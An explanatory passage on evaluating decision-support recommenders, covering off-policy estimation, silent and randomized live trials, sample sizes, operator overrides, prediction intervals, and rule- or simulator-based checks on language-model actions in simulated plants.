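For the chiller plant, the first step gives 130 for warm mornings and 71.05 for cool ones. The second step averages these over all 4,000 mornings and gives 102. Only the second model runs live, so the recommender still uses only information available at decision time.

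Coston and colleagues prefer a doubly robust version. It also estimates the propensity e(V, Z), and the second model predicts

μ(V, Z) + [1{A = a} / e(V, Z)] × [Y − μ(V, Z)].

In their theoretical bound, the errors of the two first-step models enter as a product. If either is accurate, the product is small.

Z should contain the measurements that the people making the past decisions knew at the time, even if a database received them later. A laboratory result that nobody had yet cannot have influenced the decision, so it isn't needed for this correction. If the action affected the result, including it can introduce a new bias.

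An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because it also uses only the cases that received action a. On the mornings with the chiller off, a constant prediction of 77.5 has a mean squared error of 2,144 and a prediction of 102 has one of 2,744, so the wrong prediction wins. Over all mornings, the errors would be 4,716 and 4,116. To estimate the error over all cases, Coston and colleagues apply the doubly robust formula to the squared error. With η(V, Z) for a model of the squared error, the score for each test record is

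η(V, Z) + [1{A = a} / e(V, Z)] × [(Y − ν(V))² − η(V, Z)].

Coston and colleagues tried the method on more than 30,000 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff who answer the calls decide which reports to investigate, and the model predicts whether a family would be offered services after an investigation. The staff hear the allegations, but the software could not analyze calls in real time. They therefore put the allegations and the family's race in Z, and the county's administrative records in V.

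The usual method had an estimated mean squared error of 0.290, compared with 0.249 for the two-step method and 0.248 for its doubly robust version. This is a clear improvement, but if the outcome is coded as 0 or 1, always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25, so the corrected models may be barely better than that and the usual one worse. In simulations, the doubly robust version usually did best, although the usual method could do better when there was little confounding.

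No test on the data can show that Z is complete. Coston and colleagues give the example of a parole board that hears spoken testimony. If nobody records the testimony accurately, the method may give unreliable predictions. In a plant, an operator might reduce the flow after hearing a failing pump, and that sound would be missing from Z.

*Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025) reports live results from Criteo, an advertising company that uses a model to choose the layout of banner ads. For privacy reasons, Criteo wanted a model with fewer inputs. The dropped inputs had influenced which layouts the old model chose. When the researchers refitted the model in the usual way without them, it got only 92% to 95% as many clicks as the old model.

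Their own method uses only the banners that users clicked. It pairs each one with a layout drawn at random from the old system's probabilities and trains a model to tell the two apart. Both layouts in a pair have the same user and web page, so the user and page cannot explain the difference between them. With the same reduced inputs, this model achieved 98% to 99% of the old model's clicks. Most of the original loss therefore came from confounding rather than from having less information.

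### From estimates to live results

Gilotte and colleagues also compared offline estimates from inverse propensity weighting with the results of live trials. The table shows clicks as a percentage of clicks under the production model. "Usual" is the production method and "new" is their own.

| Model | Offline estimate | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, fewer inputs | 94% | 92% to 95% |
| New, fewer inputs | 99% | 98% to 99% |
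| New, all inputs | 101.5% | 100.4% to 100.5% |
| Usual, all inputs, trained on 25% of users | 99.5% | 99.5% to 99.7% |
| New, all inputs, trained on 25% of users | 100.4% | 100.0% to 100.2% |

Three of the five estimates agree with the live results. The other two, both for the new method with all inputs, are too high. The method's estimated gain of 1.5% was about three times the gain in live operation. The researchers decided to test this model live because its estimate was good, so the optimizer's curse may have contributed to the error.

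Gilotte and colleagues also trained a model to maximize the weighted estimate directly. It beat the production model on data held back from training, but its live results did not match the estimate. They suspect that one ad slightly affects how users respond to the next, which the method does not account for, though they cannot say why this would affect the new model more than the others. Criteo's conditions were unusually good for off-policy evaluation because it had millions of clicks a day and its own software set the propensities. Errors should be larger at a plant with only a few thousand decisions, made by human operators.

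When an outcome is measured late, evaluators may have to use a substitute that misleads them. Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, studied a system that chooses one of about five notifications for each user. The company wants conversions, such as purchases or bookings, but counts them over 30 days, so the system learned from a signal available on the same day.

The messages that produced the most same-day signals tended to have the fewest conversions, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The signal had seemed a reasonable substitute for conversions because users who gave it were also more likely to convert. Both patterns can happen if active users respond and buy regardless of the message, while a catchy message also attracts people who never buy. A system that learns from such a signal will send more of the messages that are worst at producing conversions. With only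 five messages, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 13% of the time, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a warning rather than proof.

Lee and colleagues switched to another signal and ran a new live test. The data again suggested that the one-day signal would have favored messages that did only moderately or poorly after 25 days. But the new system brought no overall business gain. They attribute this to the messages performing almost equally well in the group that produced most of the conversions. They did not randomly assign the old and new signals to different users, so the test cannot show whether the switch prevented any harm.

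Shekhar and Howard held back a new rule for setting reserve prices, the lowest payments a website accepts for showing an ad, despite a high offline estimate. They used records of 53.3 million auction opportunities to test 18 new rules. The best one raised revenue by 47.7% in the replay, and by 43.9% on later data without any adjustment. The replay assumes that advertisers would have bid the same amounts under the new prices. If their reaction cut revenue by 32.3%, the 47.7% gain would disappear (1 − 1/1.477 = 0.323).

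The winning rule has another weakness, which Shekhar and Howard do not discuss. It raises the reserve price when the bid exceeds the current reserve price by at least 100 units, so a website must see the bid before setting the price. A website that fixes its reserve price before the auction could not use the rule, and one that raised the price after seeing the bid would give advertisers a strong reason to bid less. The best rule that did not use the bid gained 35.5% in the replay and 30.0% on the later data.

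They also made a doubly robust estimate, with a cautious lower value of 45.8%. They simulated a system with known probabilities because the public records do not contain the probabilities with which the old system set its prices. The estimate therefore adds little evidence about the real market.

Shekhar and Howard recommend recording what the rule would do without applying it, then running a controlled live trial. Five simpler procedures, such as picking the rule with the highest replay revenue, chose the same rule and would have launched it immediately. The full procedure was bound to be more cautious, because it permits a launch only after live evidence has established how the market responds, which no offline result could do.

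## Testing a recommender in live operation

The safest kind of live test is silent running, in which the recommender works on live data but operators do not see its advice. Because nobody acts on the advice, silent running cannot measure its effect. Measuring the effect requires a trial in which operators use the advice on some days or at some sites and work without it on others. If the gain is small, the trial can take years.

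### Running the model without showing its advice

Hospitals call silent running a "silent trial" or "shadow trial". McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list what hospitals can learn from one, including how the model performs locally, where to set risk thresholds and whether the software fits the staff's routines.

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues used a silent trial to find out why a model did worse live than offline. The model estimates the daily risk that a patient at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. It ran on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021, and only the researchers could see the scores.

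The model ranked patients about as well as it had in an offline evaluation on the previous year's patients. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 offline, a difference well within the sampling error. Its risk estimates were less accurate, however. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), rose from 0.163 to 0.189, far more than sampling error would explain.

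Patients and care had changed during the pandemic, and the live data also came through a different system from the research data. To separate the two causes, Ötles and colleagues waited until the research database contained the trial year, then ran the same model on that version of the data:

total gap = (offline score, earlier year − offline score, trial year) + (offline score, trial year − live score, trial year).

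The first difference reflects changes in patients and care. The second reflects the data supply, which Ötles and colleagues consider the main cause of the gap. Records reached the research database between a day and a week after staff entered them. The live model needed current medications and vital signs, so the team built a faster feed with a delay of up to eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift. Staff could also backdate vital signs, and the list of current patients came from a different source.

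*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a children's hospital that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 without showing the predictions to clinicians. A doctor who saw a prediction of ten days might have planned for a stay of that length and made the prediction come true.

But because a silent trial hides the model's output, it cannot reveal some of the risks of live use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) points out that radiologists who cannot see a model's output cannot come to rely on it too much. A silent trial therefore cannot show whether they would if they saw it. It also cannot show whether accurate predictions lead to better outcomes, which they did not reliably do in the hypotension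 trials.

A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no formal guidelines for hospitals running silent trials, and huge variation in methods. Some trials reported measures of no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases and found only 18 suitable studies of medical AI after the development stage. Few of these studies covered models in live use, and those that did were mostly in radiology and in high-income countries.

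In the chiller example, a silent summer would show whether the forecast arrives before 6:00, whether it is right 80% of the time, and how often the advice differs from what the operators do. If the forecast and the operators make independent errors, they disagree on about 40% of mornings. The recommender can save money only on those mornings, so if they are very rare, a larger trial may not be worth running.

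### Alternating days at one plant

An evaluator can compare the recommender with present practice at the same plant by alternating between them, for example day by day. Both then use the same equipment in the same season, so the evaluator does not need a model to predict what the plant would have used in a different period.

One day's decisions can affect the next day's costs, which statisticians call carry-over. If the recommender leaves a building cool in the evening, the old controller has less to do the next morning and gets the credit. Suppose each day with the recommender saves g in total, but a share k of this arrives the next day. With strict daily alternation,

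measured gain = (1 − k)g − kg = (1 − 2k)g.

If 10% of the saving carries over, the trial measures only 80% of the true gain. Carry-over can also exaggerate the gain, for instance if the recommender saves energy by postponing work that the old controller then has to do.

One remedy is a washout, a period after each switch that the evaluator leaves out of the analysis. Another is to switch less often. With blocks of b days, the measured gain is (1 − 2k/b)g, which is 97% of the true gain g for weekly blocks and a k of 10%. But with longer blocks, a single hot week can fall entirely on one side of the comparison.

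Randomizing the order of the methods also helps. Under strict alternation, staff know which method is next and can put off a heavy job until its turn, and anything that happens every second day always affects the same method. An evaluator can instead group the days in pairs and toss a coin to decide which method goes first in each pair. Some days will then follow a day under the same method, which never happens under strict alternation, and comparing them with days that follow a switch can reveal remaining carry-over.

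### The cooling trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a controller that learns from experience, alternating daily between it and a rule-based controller from Trane, a supplier of building controls. DeepMind and Google developed the learning controller with Trane. It ran the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, it chose settings such as water temperatures and which equipment to run.

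Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after each handover and sorted the remaining hours into buckets by outdoor temperature and building load, the amount of heat the plant had to remove. They compared the two controllers within each bucket and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each bucket. After three months at each site, the savings were about 9% and 13%. At the site for which they report details, the new controller kept within the agreed operating limits about as often as the old one.

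Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant because engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial. But a plant could get some of that larger saving by tuning its existing controller, without buying a new one.

The controller can affect the building load, but not the weather. If it supplies slightly warmer water and the plant therefore removes less heat, those hours move to a lower-load bucket, and the comparison leaves out part of the controller's effect. The limits on water temperature and comfort should keep this error small. Whether two hours is a long enough washout depends on how long the buildings stay warm or cool.

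The savings may not hold for a whole year. At the site with published details, the trial ran from mid-July to the beginning of November 2021. The controller saved more in cool weather and at low load, so a year with more hot hours would bring a smaller percentage saving. The savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the controller had more data to learn from, they had fixed software faults, or fall weather left more room for improvement. They retrained the model every day, so the 9% and 13% savings are averages over many versions of it.

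Offline testing had been difficult because the old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in the historical data. The first models learned to ignore the settings, yet still predicted energy use well from the weather and load. Such models are useless for choosing settings, but their prediction error doesn't reveal this.

The team therefore wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge. At low load, for example, two chillers use more energy than one. To test a model on this, the team took a record with two chillers running, changed the input to one chiller and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected change. They decided whether to deploy a new version mainly by its average result on a few dozen such tests, even if its ordinary prediction error was higher. They could not measure how much each improvement contributed to the savings, because every comparison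 would have needed its own long trial. Meanwhile, heat exchangers got dirty, sensors drifted and engineers changed the software that carried out the controller's commands.

### Two heating controllers in one house

A more recent field test shows how uncertain a month's results can be. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers for a heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. One planned ahead with a model that engineers had fitted in advance, and the other kept adjusting its model and priorities as it ran. After the researchers removed days with faults or missing data, 23 days remained for each controller and 65 for the ordinary thermostat.

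Mulayim and colleagues fitted the line E = β(T − T₀) to each controller's daily energy use, where T is the average outdoor temperature and T₀ is the same for all three controllers. Because T₀ is shared, the fractional saving is 1 − β_new/β_old at any outdoor temperature. They repeated the calculation with the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature in place of T, which excludes savings from keeping the house cooler.

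| Controller | Average indoor temperature | Saving (95% interval) | Saving without the effect of a cooler house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning controller | 19.1 °C | 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%) | 11.3% (7.3% to 15.2%) |
| Learning controller | 18.3 °C | 20.9% (2.6% to 38.4%) | 8.0% (4.1% to 11.9%) |

The house averaged 19.9 °C with the thermostat alone. More than half of the learning controller's saving seems to have come from keeping the house colder, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The ranking of the two controllers reverses between the columns, but neither difference is statistically significant. The interval for the difference in overall saving runs from 25 percentage points in favor of the learning controller to 20 in favor of the other.

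The planning controller alternated with the thermostat during one winter. The learning controller ran two winters later, and Mulayim and colleagues compared it with the thermostat data from that earlier winter, so its result also reflects anything else that had changed in the house. Its month of operation revealed a problem that silent running could not have. If a connection fails and the thermostat never receives a command, a learning controller may record the command as carried out and learn from a false example. They recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

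### How many days a trial needs

The chiller example shows why a month is often too short. Following the forecast saves 5.6 a day compared with present practice. If the days are independent, each arm of the trial (days with the recommender and days without it) needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

days. Here d is the gain, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the daily cost in the two arms. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gain of size d if it exists.

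A day costs 60, 100 or 200 in either arm. The standard deviation is 35.0 with the recommender and 34.0 without it, so each arm needs about 600 days. The whole trial takes about 1,200 days, which is more than three years. If the plant needs the second chiller only four months a year, the trial takes about ten years.

The recommender's gain over the fixed rule of always starting the second chiller is 16.4, and the cost of that rule never varies, so about 36 days with the recommender would be enough to confirm the gain. A gain over a weak baseline like this one is much easier to confirm than a gain over a stronger one.

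The evaluator can shorten the trial against present practice by removing variation unrelated to the recommender. One way is to compare days of similar temperature, as the cooling trial did with its buckets. Another is to have operators write down their plan each morning before a coin toss decides whether they receive the advice, and then compare only the days on which the plan and the advice differ. The table assumes that operators follow all the advice they receive and that their errors are independent of the forecast's.

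| Comparison | Length of trial, days per arm |
|---|---|
| All days together | 600 |
| Hot and mild days separately | 350 |
| Only days on which plan and advice differ | 350 |
| Both refinements | 170 |

Even the shortest version takes almost a year, and operators may plan less carefully if they expect advice to follow.

The required test length rises with the square of the precision needed, so detecting half the gain takes four times as long. Detecting a gain of 1% of present cost, or 0.9 a day, would take about 23,500 days (64 years) per arm without any adjustment. A test at a single plant with costs this variable cannot confirm a gain that small. To support a claim of a 1% gain from a three-month trial, a vendor would need either much steadier costs or many more plants.

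A short trial can also mislead when it succeeds. Three months of daily alternation gives about 45 days per arm. In the chiller example, the measured gain would have to exceed 14.3 to be statistically significant, which is more than two and a half times the true gain. Only about 12% of such trials would find a significant gain, and all of those would greatly exaggerate the saving. If companies publish mainly their successes, buyers will see mostly exaggerated results. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024), found that 81% of 86 published trials reported positive primary results. Some of this may reflect good systems, but a count of published trials cannot show how many unsuccessful ones remain unpublished.

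### Randomizing wards and sites

Alternating days works for software that controls a plant directly, but less well for advice to people, because they still remember the advice after a two-hour washout. A nurse who receives warnings about half the patients on a ward may start to watch the other half for the same signs. The comparison group then improves too, and the trial underestimates the effect.

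A cluster-randomized trial avoids much of this by assigning whole groups, such as wards, hospitals or plants, to use the recommender or not. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, call this the typical design for testing decision support. They explain that researchers rarely randomize a model's individual outputs because random alarms would undermine the staff's trust and so weaken the effect the trial is meant to measure.

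The drawback is that people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. With m patients in each group and a correlation of ρ between patients in the same group, N patients are worth only

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Twenty wards with 50 patients each and a correlation of 0.02 have 1,000 patients, worth about 505. With ten times as many patients on the same wards, the 10,000 are worth only about 910. A company planning such a trial should therefore add sites before it adds months.

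### Applying one trial to an updated model

By the end of a long trial, the developer may have replaced the model. Chen and Oberst propose using the trial's data to estimate what the new version would achieve. They assume that an outcome depends on the case, the model's output for that case, and the model's overall performance, which affects how far staff trust it. They add three assumptions:

- For the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
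- One output is neutral, such as giving no alarm, and staff who receive it act as they would without a model.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

The calculation goes through the kinds of cases one by one. Where the new model gives no alarm, the evaluator uses the outcomes of similar cases without an alarm, including those from the comparison group. Where it gives an alarm, the result depends on which models in the trial also gave one:

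- If an equally good model did, its outcomes apply directly.
- If only a worse model did, its outcomes are a lower bound and the upper bound is the best possible outcome.
- If only a better model did, its outcomes are an upper bound and the lower bound is the worst possible outcome.
- If no model did, the outcome could be anything between the minimum and the maximum.

Suppose a trial tested an alarm at a risk score of 60, and the hospital now wants to lower the threshold to 50. Nobody has seen how patients with scores between 50 and 60 fare with an alarm. If they make up 10% of patients, the bounds on the survival rate are at least 10 percentage points apart, which is probably too wide to be useful. Raising the threshold is easier to assess, because the trial includes both low-scoring patients without an alarm and high-scoring patients with one.

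Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a simulated trial of 5,000 patients in four equally common groups, A to D. Group A is the most likely to fall ill, but doctors already watch these patients closely, so an alarm does little to improve their survival. The table gives exact values calculated from the simulation's probabilities.

| Model | Groups with an alarm | Correct predictions | Survival | Bounds from the trial |
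|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms (in the trial) | None | 32.5% | 30% | |
| First model in the trial | B | 42.5% | 44% | |
| Second model in the trial | C and D | 37.5% | 57% | |
| First update | B, C and D | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 82.5% |
| Second update | A and B | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 62.5% |

The second update is the most accurate, but it would save fewer patients than the second model in the trial, because its alarms for group A do little good. A hospital that picked updates by accuracy would choose it. Judged by the bounds, the first update is better, since even the lower bound on its survival rate is above the survival rate of every model in the trial.

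A trial with at least two models can also test the assumptions. If patients for whom both models give an alarm do worse with the better model, the first assumption is false. If patients without an alarm fare differently depending on which model is running, the second is false. This could happen if frequent alarms leave nurses less time for other patients. Passing these tests does not prove the assumptions, but Chen and Oberst recommend trials of several reasonably good models partly so that researchers can run the tests.

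The method still requires a randomized trial. It also treats performance as a single number, although staff may trust a model for some patients and not for others. Finally, it assumes that patients and staff respond as they did during the trial, which becomes less certain each year.

### Which offline scores predict live results

Companies with millions of users run many live experiments, so they can check how well their offline scores predict the results. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) did this for a conversational assistant at Meta. Their raw offline score estimates how likely users are to start a new session within six hours. A calibrated version combines this score with other information available before launch, such as whether a candidate model belongs to a more capable class than the current one.

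They fixed the calibration, then computed predictions for experiments that had not yet run. The table covers 113 comparisons from eight of these experiments. A call is a prediction that engagement will clearly rise or fall.

| Models compared | Offline score | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | Live result unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different capability class | Raw | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0 |
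| Different capability class | Calibrated | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Same capability class | Raw | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
| Same capability class | Calibrated | 42 | 25 | 0 | 17 |

The calibrated score looks excellent overall, but the improvement comes almost entirely from comparisons between classes. In an earlier batch of experiments, knowing the class alone corrected nearly all the errors, and without the class the calibrated score also got the direction wrong. The last two rows describe the situation of a developer choosing between two similar versions. In those rows, calibration made little difference, and about 40% of the calls had no clear live result to confirm them.

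The results concern only the direction of a change, so they do not show whether a forecast gain of 5% would turn out to be 5%. Criteo's comparison of estimated and actual clicks was more informative about size. Li and colleagues made their predictions before the experiments but did not fix their analysis plan in advance. They recommend the score only for deciding which candidates to test live first.

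Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, studied which offline scores predict clicks and sales at OTTO, a German online shop. They trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they showed five random groups of users a total of 26.5 million recommendations, using a different setting for each group.

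One offline score was recall, which measured how often the next item a user clicked was among the model's top 20. A setting with 1% higher recall got about 0.9% more clicks per recommendation shown, but the share of clicks that led to an order was about 0.2% lower. A second score, the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to an order, predicted that conversion rate. The product of the two scores predicted the number of items sold.

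These relationships may not hold for other models. All five groups used the same model, so the experiment shows what happens when a developer shifts that model's balance between clicks and orders. A different model might achieve higher recall by recommending items that users would have found anyway. The experiment also compared only five settings, so the results are less certain than the millions of recommendations make them look.

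## What operators can check and correct before acting

A live trial shows whether a recommender saves money on average over months, but an operator has perhaps a few minutes to decide whether to follow a single recommendation. Nobody can check in that time whether the prediction behind it is right. The table lists what the operator of the chiller plant can check instead.

| Question | What the operator can do at 6:00 |
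|---|---|
| Are the inputs fresh? | See whether the forecast is from 5:00 today or from yesterday |
| Are they plausible? | Compare the temperature sensor with a second one |
| Does the morning resemble past ones? | Look up past mornings with similar readings |
| Is the action within limits? | Confirm that the second chiller has power and water and is not under repair |
| Can the operator undo it? | Find out how long a late start would take |
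| Will the day be hot? | Nothing; the answer comes at noon |

The wastewater simulator built by Simethy and colleagues takes in each sensor reading along with a flag for missing values and the time since the sensor last reported. An operator's screen could show the same information. Simethy and colleagues also tested what happens when sensors fail before a forecast starts, and the error in the variables they monitored rose by at most 10%. Operators can use a test like this to learn which missing readings they can ignore.

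An operator needs independent evidence to judge whether a reading is plausible. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies on securely adding AI to the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It recommends training staff to compare a model's output with vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. A soft sensor that uses the same instruments as the recommender does not provide independent evidence.

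Software can help to judge whether a case resembles past data. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a chemical plant with 42 monitored signals and used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns in which signals usually rise and fall together. From normal operation they kept 23 patterns. For each new set of readings, their monitor calculates

T² = Σ tₖ² / λₖ and Q = Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)².

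Here tₖ is the strength of pattern k, λₖ is its usual variance, zᵢ is a standardized reading and ẑᵢ is the value that the patterns imply for it. T² is large when the plant is far from its average state. Q is large when readings that usually move together stop doing so. Suppose two pressure gauges always move together. If both are one standard deviation above average, T² is 1 and Q is 0. If one is one standard deviation above average and the other is one below, T² is 0 and Q is 2. This second combination shows that something is wrong, even though neither reading is unusual on its own.

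In four tests, the monitor detected a failed pump, a loss of cooling and a biased sensor within two minutes, and a slowly failing valve after 8.5 minutes. Finding the cause was harder, and a simple diagnosis based on the monitor ranked a true fault first in only 14 of 20 fault scenarios. A case that looks familiar can also turn out badly, like the bioreactor runs that looked alike for three days and then diverged.

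### When one fact justifies an override

If p is the probability of heat, leaving the second chiller off costs 60 + 140p on average, and starting it costs 100. Starting it is cheaper on average if p exceeds 40/140 = 2/7, or about 29%. After a mild forecast, p is about 10%, so the recommender advises leaving the second chiller off.

Suppose the operator knows that a large vaccine delivery arrived overnight and would spoil in the heat. A hot day without the second chiller would then cost 700 instead of 200. The threshold falls to 40/640, or about 6%, so the operator should start the chiller. Following the model's advice would cost about 122 on average, compared with 100 for starting the chiller. The override can be right even when the forecast is good, because the model had no information about the delivery.

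Other facts change the probability instead. Their effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability of heat divided by the probability of mild weather. The threshold of 2/7 corresponds to odds of 0.4, and after a mild forecast the odds are 0.06/0.56, or about 0.11. To justify an override, among days with the same forecast, a fact must be at least 3.7 times as common on hot days as on mild ones.

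The operators' sense of whether a morning is warm does not meet this standard. In the shift log described earlier, 87.5% of hot days and 37.5% of mild days began with a warm morning, a ratio of only 2.3. If this sense and the forecast err independently, a warm morning after a mild forecast raises the probability of a hot day to 20%, which is still below the threshold. A cool morning after a hot forecast lowers it from 63% to 26%, so the operator should overrule the advice and leave the chiller off. This saves about 4 on each such morning, or an average of 0.5 a day over the year.

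### Which advice operators refuse

If operators always follow the recommender's advice, it saves 5.6 a day compared with present practice. If they follow it on 70% of mornings, chosen without regard to the day's conditions, and use their own judgment on the others, the gain falls to 0.7 × 5.6, or about 3.9. If refusals depend on conditions, the share of advice they follow is a poor guide to the gain.

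| How operators use the advice | Mornings on which their action matches it | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow it | 100% | 5.6 |
| Ignore it on a random 30% of mornings | 88% | 3.9 |
| Refuse to leave off a chiller they had planned to start | 73% | 1.4 |
| Overrule a hot forecast when the morning feels cool | 88% | 6.1 |

In the second row, operators who ignore the advice often do what it recommends anyway, so their actions match it on 88% of mornings. Operators in the last row also match it on 88% of mornings, but their gain is more than 50% larger because they refuse only the advice they have reason to doubt. The cautious operators in the third row accept every suggestion to run more equipment and none to run less. They seem to follow most of the advice but lose three quarters of the gain. To find out whether uptake is a problem, a plant should look only at mornings when the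 advice differs from the operator's plan.

### Intervals, abstention and ways back

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome in a stated share of cases. One common method, split conformal prediction, uses the model's errors on past cases not used to fit it. With 99 such errors, the developer takes the 90th smallest in size, q, and sets the interval to the prediction plus or minus q. If the next case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th in size among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q.

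The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Zong and colleagues point out that a soft sensor that worked well in validation can drift away from the real process after a change of feedstock, maintenance work or a new control policy. An interval based on its earlier errors would then miss the true value more often than stated, while its narrow width still suggested an accurate prediction. Developers can recalculate q from recent errors, but they need laboratory measurements to calculate those errors, so the interval stays too narrow at least until the results arrive.

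Even in stable conditions, the 90% coverage is an average. If one day in ten is unusual, an interval can have 90% coverage overall while containing the actual value on 95% of ordinary days and only 45% of unusual ones, which are the days when operators need it most.

A recommender can also abstain and leave the decision to the operator. One reason to abstain is that the two actions have similar average costs. In the chiller example, these costs differ by 140 × |p − 2/7|, so when p is between 20% and 40%, the wrong choice costs at most 16 more on average. A little extra information can change which action is better in this range, so it is sensible to ask the operator. The other reason is that the situation is unfamiliar, so p may be badly wrong even if it is far from the threshold.

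Zong and colleagues built a form of abstention into their correction layer. A language model uses shift logs and maintenance records to classify the soft sensor's probable error, such as a fixed offset or a slower response. The layer then makes a limited correction, which it shrinks or drops when the records are unclear, the signals conflict or the new state is too far from known operation. This protects the plant from a bad correction, but when the layer drops its correction, the operator is left with the soft sensor's original estimate, which may still be badly wrong.

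A good prediction matters less when operators can reverse their actions. Suppose the chiller operator can tell by ten o'clock whether the day is turning hot, and a late start cuts the cost of a hot day from 200 to 130. Leaving the chiller off each morning and starting it only when needed costs 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 130 = 81 a day, which is less than the 83.6 it costs to follow the forecast with no way to correct a mistake. Using both the forecast and the late start costs 79.4, so the late start reduces the forecast's value from 16.4 a day to 1.6. Before paying for a better model, operators should find out whether they can make late corrections cheaper.

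For settings such as temperature and flow, operators can take a small step, watch the response and undo the step if the response is wrong. This works if the response is fast and larger than the normal variation. In a slow process, operators may take several small steps before the first one shows its effect. In one scenario that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, an unchecked language model repeatedly lowered production and changed the pressure target in response to a failing hydrogen vent. The plant stopped almost four hours into the run, after the vent was working again, because the changes had upset the balance of liquid elsewhere.

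The last resort is to return to the old controller or manual operation. CISA recommends setting thresholds for this in advance, such as a minimum level of model performance. It also warns that operators who rely on a model may lose the skills they need when it fails. Using the old method regularly should help, and a trial that alternates days with and without the recommender already provides this practice.

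### Checking an action with rules or a simulator

Restricting a model to permitted actions does not ensure that its recommendations are useful. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) used language models to choose hourly settings for a simulated heat pump with a cold store. The models could pick only from a fixed list, and ordinary controllers carried out their choices. With the older GPT-4o choosing the settings, the building still produced more carbon emissions than it did without storage, while GPT-5 came close to the best possible result.

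Vyas and Mercangöz compared several ways to check a language model's proposed actions before carrying them out. They used a simulated acetone plant with a reactor, a distillation column, 22 alarms, spare pumps and 11 automatic safety functions that the model could not bypass. They ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a leak or a loss of cooling. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

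In each decision, the model could propose up to three commands and had up to four attempts to get a plan accepted. All plans had to use valid commands and settings. Beyond that, the study compared five arrangements:

- No further check.
- A language-model judge, which was a second call to the same model.
- A digital twin, a simulator that ran the plan for 30 minutes from the plant's current state and compared it with doing nothing.
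- Fixed rules, which required the model to cite trusted measurements, name the hazard and follow operating procedures.
- The same rules followed by a 30-minute simulation.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

| Model | No check | Model judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, frequent decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
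| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the model could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted once when a fault appeared and again only after a new serious alarm or pump failure. The digital twin and the rules helped GPT-5 nano much more when it acted often, perhaps because it then had more chances to do harm. But the two protocols also differed in how they diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so the difference can't be attributed to how often the model acted.

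In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama, the smallest model, did nothing when its plans went unchecked, although starting the spare pump would have solved the problem. With the rules, it started the spare within 2.5 minutes. A check that can only reject plans cannot add a missing action, so the improvement probably came from the structured form the model had to fill in, the feedback it received or the different planning step used with the rules. Vyas and Mercangöz also credit the whole arrangement, not just the rules.

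Simulation helped most where an action had effects in another part of the plant. When a drum was leaking, the unchecked GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the run, whereas it would have stopped at 46 minutes without any intervention. With the digital twin, the same model reduced production and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

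But the digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its hidden faults. A real plant's simulator has its own errors and has to estimate the plant's current state from incomplete readings. The researchers also paused the simulated plant while the software computed each decision. With Mistral and the digital twin, a decision took 405 seconds on average. In the fastest scenario, the plant stopped about 410 seconds after a pump failed, so in real time the advice would probably have come too late.

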